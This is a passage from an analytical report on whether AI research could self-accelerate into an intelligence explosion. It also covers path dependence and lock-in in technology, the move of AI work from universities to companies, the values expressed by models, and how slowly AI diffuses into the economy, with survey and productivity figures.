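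In an independent check published in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often agents fail, but they suggest that engineering skill isn't enough for open-ended research.

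Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. This finding is compatible with each person producing four times as much. By Amdahl's law, if staff work accounts for half of the time that progress takes and becomes four times faster, progress becomes only 1.6 times faster. For the pace to double, staff work would have to account for two-thirds of the time.

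Anthropic has already hit one such bottleneck. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Claude now reviews every proposed change too. The company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop has passed the threshold for sustaining itself, which corresponds to one new fission per fission in Yudkowsky's pile. They multiply three effects: how much better algorithms get when research effort increases, how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve, and how much research effort increases when AI gets more capable. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

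They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the first two effects at about 1 and 6.5. By those estimates, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive between the two releases, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, which is about three-fifths of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

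This result depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and the other estimates are unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But if staff became only twice as productive, the gain was about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold with either efficiency figure. They think the gain per point has been rising and that the loop could sustain itself in the near future.

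A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that training requires, the others increasingly limit progress, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that then fade. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, one that already uses chips at 50 per cent of their possible efficiency can improve only twofold.

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. For AI to take over more of the research, it has to become capable of more tasks and do them with less computing power. Without the efficiency gains, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would only spread them over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably growing fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency growth is close to the threshold. The share of simulations with an explosion ranges from none in the fifth with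 the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, and including it could only make an explosion harder.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that AI has not yet raised productivity enough, but newer systems are probably getting close. If AI research became fully automated and current estimates of its returns held, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This assumes that no other bottleneck emerges, which Thorstad and Lambert doubt.

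A slower loop also runs through the economy. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. But every cycle depends on customers, investors and factories, so it can't support the claim that AI research needs nothing from society.

### Which limits are social

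One way to separate social limits from physical and technical ones is to imagine that everyone wanted AI research to move as fast as possible. Good ideas would still get harder to find, transistors still could not be smaller than atoms, and experiments would still take time. These limits make an explosion less likely, but they don't support the social critique, because they would apply equally to a machine that owned its own factories.

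Other limits would disappear or become much weaker. Investors would provide the money, and local opposition would no longer stop data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition got at least 20 US projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Electricity and chips belong partly in each group, because power stations and chip factories take time to build even when everybody wants them, and longer when people object.

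Human control over research is also partly a social limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides the automation of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. It counts the process as complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all three without people. A company whose agents could do everything might still require a person to approve each large training run, and its research could then go no faster than those approvals allowed. But the company could drop the requirement, especially if a rival had done so, which makes this limit less dependable than a shortage of chips.

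Physical limits can also strengthen social ones. If thinking can't replace experiments, faster AI research will keep requiring new chips and power, and the people who finance, supply or license them will have repeated chances to refuse. If it can, a laboratory could go much further with the hardware it already has. Governments could still order it to stop, but they would have to notice what it was doing internally and would have less time to act.

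## How past choices, institutions and values shape which AI is built

Investors and governments help decide whether AI research goes ahead, and by funding some projects and not others, they also influence what kind of AI people build. Earlier decisions narrow the options too, since a laboratory today works with chips, methods and business models that other people chose for their own reasons. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that present options depend on earlier events, including small or accidental ones. It can end in lock-in, where an earlier choice has become too costly to reverse, even if another would have been better.

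### Arthur's adoption model

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), showed how sensible individual choices can produce lock-in. Suppose people arrive one at a time, in an order nobody knows in advance, and each chooses permanently between technologies A and B. At the start, half of them value A at 10 points and B at 8, while the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value for everybody, because experience improves the design and more people know how to use it.

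| Person | Favourite | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth person favours B but does better with A, and everyone who comes later also does better with A. Once either technology leads by more than 2 adopters, its lead outweighs the 2-point preference. Puffert's *Path Dependence* tabulates a version in which ten adopters add one point, so the lead has to exceed 20.

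If each new adopter is equally likely to favour A or B, one technology takes over after nine adopters on average, and after only three in a quarter of cases. The same people can produce either result, depending on the order in which they arrive. If the first six include three supporters of each technology, the group that arrives first wins because the other group joins it. The subsidy needed to reverse the outcome also grows quickly. If A's supporters arrive first, slightly more than 1 point would keep the sixth person with B, but after another hundred people have chosen A, it would take more than 102 points.

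Quality still affects which technology wins. If A were worth 1 point more to everyone than in the table, it would win two times out of three. If it were worth 3 points more, even B's supporters would choose it from the start, and the order of arrival would make no difference. In this version of the model, the order of arrival determines the winner only when the technologies are close enough in value for people to disagree about which is better.

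Arthur also described a case in which everyone agrees and still ends up worse off. Technology A starts at 10 points and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. After 90 adopters, B would be worth 31 points and A only 19, but nobody ever tries B because the first adopter would get 4 points instead of 10.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), a working paper containing an earlier version of the model, explains when lock-in should not happen. Some technologies become more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have used the best dam sites. Such technologies share the market in predictable proportions. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of extra adopters run out.

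### Railway gauge and the doubts about lock-in

Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails, is a well-documented real case. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) traces the most common gauge to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson tested early steam locomotives. For the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, Stephenson used the tramways' gauge plus half an inch, or 4 feet 8½ inches. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Other engineers copied Stephenson, and new lines matched the lines they connected to. More than half of the world's railways now use his gauge, although most railway engineers would prefer a slightly wider one.

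Some countries and companies chose differently and later regretted it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built Britain's Great Western Railway with rails seven feet apart, and the company finished converting them to standard gauge in 1892. Spain still uses a wide gauge on most of its network and has put off converting it because of the estimated cost of $5 billion. North America had nine regions with their own standard gauges by the 1860s, but almost all of them had converted by 1886, when railway companies in the South altered 13,000 miles of track in two days. Companies therefore escaped lock-in where trade between regions made conversion worthwhile and they could agree on a date.

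In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. An early choice can persist harmlessly, as when chance decides between two equally good systems. It can also turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They count a bad outcome as a market failure only if people could have known better and had a feasible way to do better, and they think such cases are very hard to establish. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then raise the price.

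They also attacked the best-known supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard. They showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were unreliable, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent, too little to justify retraining typists.

David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replies that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. He had made the QWERTY keyboard famous as an example of history's influence, and it can be one even if switching to another layout would not be worthwhile. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, places Puffert between the two camps. Railway builders lacked perfect foresight, but some understood that early adopters attract later ones and tried to impose their own gauge.

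Britain's small coal wagons are closer to a proven case of harm. Puffert reports an estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law made the railways either carry them or compensate the owners. This institutional arrangement kept the small wagons in use until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War, and the problem went away soon afterwards.

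Critics of singularity theories have to prove avoidable harm to argue that somebody should have chosen differently or that a government should intervene now, but not to argue that AI could have taken another form.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020), a computer scientist, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential method for training one by the 1980s, but training requires a huge number of simple multiplications, and ordinary processors did too few of them at once. Graphics processors, developed for video games, could do many in parallel. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, as Hooker recounts,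 researchers managed the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

Chip makers and gamers chose the hardware, mostly without thinking about AI, and researchers chose methods to match it. A Google team introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017 and recommended it partly because it trained quickly on parallel hardware. Chip makers then adapted their products to such networks. A contributor to the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes an idea that doesn't suit these chips as a high-risk long shot.

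Hooker gives the example of the capsule network, an alternative design for recognising images that was held back because its operations ran poorly on specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion could be held back in the same way. A text-diffusion model refines a whole passage in repeated steps, whereas most language models write one piece of a word at a time.

Research methods fit Arthur's model better than most commercial products, because nobody owns most methods and so nobody can profit from subsidising their first users. But neural networks were delayed for decades rather than permanently excluded, and once their value was clear, Google designed its own chips for them, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. A company that believed in text diffusion could do the same. It is hard to say how much AI has lost through the hardware lottery, because ideas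 that nobody has developed at scale have no results to compare.

### From universities to companies

Universities produced much of the early research behind today's AI, but companies now build almost all the leading systems. Industry produced over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI identified no notable model from a university in 2024. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting computing power.

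Universities stopped building leading AI models without anyone deciding that they should. Companies chose to spend heavily on chips and salaries, many researchers chose to join them, and governments chose not to match the spending. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the $1.5 billion that the American government allocated to non-defence academic AI research with a similar sum that Google spent on DeepMind alone. The gap then widened because the companies' models brought in money for more chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that large firms can also pay for big projects from their own funds and book scarce capacity years ahead. The computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, so a university that kept the same hardware would fall behind by a factor of 16 to 25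 in two years.

Universities still publish more papers on large general-purpose models than companies do. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies, although Google and Microsoft published more than any single university. Academics can study small models and efficient methods, but it has become harder to reproduce a leading model, check its maker's claims about it, or pursue an expensive idea that has no obvious customers.

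A publicly funded alternative was technically possible. In 2022, a project with more than a thousand researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. But BLOOM came two years after GPT-3, and governments did not fund successors that could keep up with the companies' models. Public institutions could have owned more of the technology, but BLOOM gives no reason to think they would have advanced it as fast.

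### Open and closed models

Companies also choose how much of a model to release. If a model has open weights, anyone can download the numbers it learned in training, then run and modify the model. Customers of a closed model can only send requests to the company's computers. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but offered GPT-3 only as a service and withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of their Llama and R1 models, and other firms could then build on them.

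Even companies that release weights often don't disclose how they trained the model. Fudan University's summary of the AI Index reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without training code and only four were fully open source. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

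A closed release makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or test safety claims, but the company can still publish the weights later. Once thousands of people have copies of an openly released model, the developer cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. This lock-in is stricter than that of railway gauge, since no amount of money would reverse it. Its effects fade, though, as newer models make the old one less useful.

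### Replacing or assisting workers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the direction of technology is a choice, and that the people with the most power usually make it. They question the common assumption that more productive technology eventually raises wages. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much an additional worker would produce, and a machine can raise average output per worker without raising that amount.

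Suppose ten people in a warehouse each pack 100 parcels a day. If a robot takes over 600 of the 1,000 parcels, the firm needs only four packers, and output per worker rises from 100 to 250. But another packer would still add only 100 parcels, so the firm has no new reason to hire or raise wages. If a better scanner instead lets each person pack 150 parcels, another packer would add 150. Acemoglu and Johnson want more inventions like the scanner, and more that create new tasks for people.

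Acemoglu and Johnson think employers often automate even when the gains are small, partly because institutions reward it. By their account, the United States taxes labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. With taxes of 25 and 5 per cent, a worker who earns $100 costs the firm $125, and a $110 machine that does the same job costs $115.50. The firm buys the machine, although the worker would be cheaper without the taxes. Acemoglu and Johnson also point to early industrial Britain, where wages hardly rose for decades while mill owners mechanised. Workers gained more later, as technology created new jobs and workers won the vote and the right to organise.

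The sociologist Craig Calhoun argued in the Los Angeles Review of Books that new technologies reflect investments, and that recent AI developed while many Western countries were strengthening corporations relative to workers and citizens. The stated aims of AI companies give some support to this argument. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which describes replacing human workers.

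There is good evidence that economic conditions affect the direction of invention. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces age faster adopt and develop more industrial robots. But that is a response to a shortage of workers, so it doesn't show that power determines the direction. The distinction between replacing and assisting workers is also less clear for AI than for robots and scanners. The same language model can help a programmer or do the programmer's job, so much of the choice is made by the employer who buys the model rather than the company that builds it. An AI company can still influence that choice by training models to work alone for days or to work well with a person who stays in charge.

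### Whose values models express

Developers also build values into models, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by choosing texts and raters without much thought about the result. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as religion, trust and obedience to authority, and compared the answers with data from 107 countries and territories. All five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newer models to answer as a person from a given country or territory, the answers moved closer to the local ones for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories.

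The opinions that models express depend on human feedback as well as on the text they learn from. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. Models that had not been trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. After OpenAI trained its models on human feedback, their answers were closer to those of liberal, well-educated people. The company's choice of raters and instructions evidently changed the opinions its models expressed, whether or not anyone intended it.

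Models from different countries also differ when nobody asks them for an opinion directly. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked nearly twenty models to describe about 4,000 political figures, then measured how favourable each description was. The results differed between models from different parts of the world, and between languages for the same model.

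The clearest differences between models concern national politics. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent of the time and Baidu's 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3 per cent of the time. Because all the questions were about Chinese politics, the study can't show which country's models are more constrained overall. But the result is what one would expect from companies that must follow China's rules on AI content.

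Jedlička calls early decisions of this kind "foundational imprints" and suggests that developers may pass them on to later models. It is uncertain how hard these imprints are to change. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer the questions it had refused, and reported that the model's reasoning ability was nearly unchanged. That suggests values can be much easier to change than railway gauges, at least for someone who has the weights. Measurements of models' values are also fragile. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models often give different answers to the same political question when they can reply freely instead of picking from a list.

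### The case for convergence

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all of this and reply that it affects only the details. In their view, rival developers will reach much the same capabilities whatever path they take, just as several inventors arrived at the jet engine and the telephone.

Near-simultaneous invention also occurs in AI. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published similar training methods within days of each other. Differences in national investment have not produced equal differences in performance. Quartz, citing the AI Index, reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, compared with $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese state funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since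 2000. Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on a ranking based on users' preferences.

Scaling trends point the same way. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that they could predict a language model's error, L, from its size and the amount of text it had learned from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and the other symbols on the right are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the error approaches E. The formula has no term for the developer's nationality, business model or politics. Two laboratories that use the same method, similar text, and the same N and D should get about the same error.

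Models even make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One would expect this if the problem itself, more than the developer, determines what a capable model learns.

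But these laboratories do not work independently. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same internet text, and Stanford HAI notes that almost all their computing power comes from chips made at a single foundry in Taiwan. DeepSeek and Moonshot also knew from OpenAI's announcement that a reasoning model was possible. Similarly, Belgium, France and Austria had the same railway gauge in the 1840s because all three had copied Stephenson, not because engineering required it. The constants in the scaling formula come from experiments with transformers, so they can't show how an undeveloped alternative would have performed.

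The evidence for convergence is therefore strong for developers who start from the same methods, but much weaker for AI in general. It still undermines the idea that one company's or country's choices will hold back capability everywhere, as long as competitors can copy what works.

Arthur's model helps explain why history might matter less for capability than for other features of AI. Nearly all buyers want more capable AI, so a method with a large advantage will win whatever order people try the methods in. Buyers agree much less about who should own a model, whether its weights should be open or what it should say about politics, so accident and power can have more influence on these features. Similarly, railways carried coal and passengers on both sides of the Spanish-French border, but most trains couldn't cross it because the track gauges differed.

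The exception is Arthur's second example, in which everyone prefers the method that is better at first and nobody develops the one with more potential. If transformers stopped improving well before they could do AI research on their own, past choices would have limited capability itself. The limit might last for years, because another method would need its own chips, software and experienced engineers. Companies with today's budgets could probably develop an alternative faster than the few researchers who kept working on neural networks before 2012 did, but they would have to know which one to fund.

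History can also affect the order in which capabilities arrive. Programming came early partly because the internet contains a lot of code and a computer can automatically check whether a program works. But companies also pursued it because customers would pay for it and their own engineers could use it. If they had put the same effort into household robots or medical diagnosis, AI might now be equally impressive but much less useful for building its successor.

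## From new capabilities to effects on society

A company can train a new model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, pay for it, train its staff and satisfy a regulator before any patient benefits. Many critics of singularity theories focus on this delay. Its length depends on diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology and change how they work to use it.

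### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for slow diffusion in their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They call AI a "normal" technology because they expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and because they think people can and should stay in control of it.

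They distinguish the invention of AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. They divide the later stages into early use and a slower adaptation of organisations and laws. The examples below come from slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Cost of computing; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
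| Innovation | Companies build products | An AI code editor | Unreliable models; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals learn to use the products | People making simple apps with AI | Habit and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation | Regulation; the need for many people to agree |

Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see that the delay in replacing it causes problems.

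The essay's main evidence about high-stakes uses comes from about fifty systems that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It used antibiotic prescriptions as one sign of sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

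Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In their September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they explain that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

Driverless cars show both the strength and the weakness of this claim. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. A driverless fleet that was just as dangerous would have a 5 per cent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. A company that judges safety by deaths alone therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars are safer. Better software doesn't reduce that number. A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would need 82 years to cover the distance, but 10,000 would need 300 days. The time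 needed therefore depends on how many cars the authorities allow on the road and how much evidence they demand.

The guide says that the limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, which is both a forecast and a recommendation. Some external limits, such as the time a disease takes to develop, will hold regardless of what anyone wants, but others will hold only as long as regulators, insurers and managers insist on them.

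In a footnote, the guide concedes that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This is consistent with the claim that external limits would still apply after self-improvement, but it is a reason to be less confident in that claim. The evidence for slow diffusion comes from technologies that could not improve themselves or help people work out how to use them.

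### How factories took up electricity

The essay's historical case is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan introduced their light bulbs around 1879, and the first central power stations opened soon afterwards. But David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, cites the same work as showing that only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Electricity's share of factory power took about two more decades to reach half.

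In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement, using each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" saved little, because the building and the order of work stayed the same.

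The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how a factory without heavy overhead shafts could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order in which the product needed them, so materials moved faster and did not travel back and forth. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

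Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year on the same measure, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

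Owners had good reasons to wait. Many had factories that ran well on steam or water power, and it didn't pay to pull them down. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies replaced small generators. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new layout for many different industries, and few people had experience with it.

A less obvious cause of the surge of the 1920s was a change in the labour market. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep workers, which suited the new factories, where one careless worker could disrupt the whole line. David and Wright attribute the surge to this change and electrification together.

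David (2000), writing a decade after his first paper, listed in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* what a general-purpose technology needs before it raises productivity: new plant, skills, forms of organisation, laws and regulations, and habits of mind. He wrote that these changes typically take decades. American productivity growth had begun to recover by then, and Pethokoukis thinks the 1990s boom made David look prescient.

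Electrification is good evidence that a superior technology can spread for forty years before it does much for productivity, but not that AI will take as long. Much of the delay came from factory buildings that lasted for decades, and the timing of the productivity surge depended on a war and on immigration law. A law firm can start using a language model without replacing its offices. It may have to change how it trains junior lawyers, what it charges for and who answers for mistakes, but nobody knows how long that takes or can work it out from the history of factories.

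### The speed of ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the usual counterexample to the claim that new technologies spread slowly. It reached 100 million users about two months after its release in late 2022, faster than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. Anyone with a browser could use it for free, without first rebuilding existing systems.

The guide to "AI as Normal Technology" calls it misleading to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of social networks and Netflix, because social networks are of little use until a person's friends have joined and Netflix charged a subscription from the start. Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT by drawing on Instagram's users, but turned out to be something of a disappointment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once curious people had tried ChatGPT, it took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. That was a weak reason to expect the growth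 to fade, though. In October 2025 Altman said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

Their better point is that deployment differs from diffusion. OpenAI can give a new feature to all its users in a day, but that doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Use increased sharply only when ChatGPT began switching to such models automatically. This example supports the distinction, but it also shows that a change in product design can increase use quickly when the obstacle is that people don't choose the feature from a menu.

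By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had taken three years to reach 20 per cent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues, however, that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Assuming that people were about 25 per cent more productive while using it, the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Computers were also expensive, so buying one was a stronger sign of serious use than opening a free account.

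### What the current figures measure

The longest official series on firms' use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a national sample of businesses every two weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that the share using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. It was around 9 per cent by mid-2025. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), it was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026.

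Part of that last jump comes from a change in the survey's wording. A Federal Reserve (2026) note explains that the Bureau had asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and in November 2025 began to ask about use in any business function. A firm that uses AI only to write job advertisements now counts as using AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

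Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed and how the responses are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The figure rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of staff, because large firms use AI more. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41 per cent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably use it without their employer's knowledge.

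We can roughly compare the spread of AI with that of electricity by looking at the ratio of users to non-users, which grows by a steady percentage when a technology follows the usual S-shaped curve. For electric power in factories, that ratio grew by about 17 per cent a year from 1900 to 1919 and 15 per cent a year in the 1920s. For American firms using AI, it grew by about 50 per cent a year between February 2024 and mid-2025, and about 46 per cent a year over the eight months of data from the new question. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in a little over three years and 80 per cent in about seven.

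By these figures, AI is therefore spreading about three times as fast as factory electrification did, but the figures measure very different things. The electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, while the Census counts any firm that uses AI, even if only to draft one letter a month. The equivalent figure for 1900 would be the share of factories with at least one electric motor, which must have been much higher than 5 per cent.

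*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that large companies were using AI more intensively, but found little sign of a wider payoff. Of companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of all companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These figures come from managers reporting on their own companies to a consultancy that sells advice on AI, and a company can spend heavily on a useful project before it earns anything. Still, David would have predicted this pattern for an early stage.

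Revenue growth looks more dramatic. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). People who pay for something presumably find it useful, so revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a count of accounts.

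Forty billion dollars is only about 0.04 per cent of annual world output. If it tripled every year for three years, it would reach about 1 per cent. The industry is small, but at its current growth rate it could be enormous by 2030. People who accept these figures still disagree about whether that rate will last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to fall as AI reaches tasks that require organisations to change, while the AI Futures Project expects better models to keep it high.

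Figures on AI use also measure different things. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, one point more than the year before. The 76 per cent can include a doctor who asks whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems. The survey comes closer to measuring how often AI contributes to a diagnosis, but neither figure measures how often AI changed a decision.

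### Code written and software released

Programming is the best place to look for an effect because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and linked their activity to records of which AI tools they used. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar developers and compared the two groups' activity before and after adoption.

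Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone. However, according to MIT Sloan, the number of finished releases rose by only 30 per cent.

The gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. IT Brew reports that with agents that work alongside a programmer, lines of code rose by 741 per cent, pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the main project) by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for publishing it.

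Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means one can barely replace the other. In a standard production function that weights the two equally, raising AI effort by 180 per cent while human effort stays the same raises output by about 24 per cent, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the calculation shows why a further doubling of the code that AI writes might add little to output while people do the rest.

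Another loss occurs after release. Across four large app stores, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so a new one mostly takes time from an old one. In such a market, AI can make every producer faster without making customers much better off.

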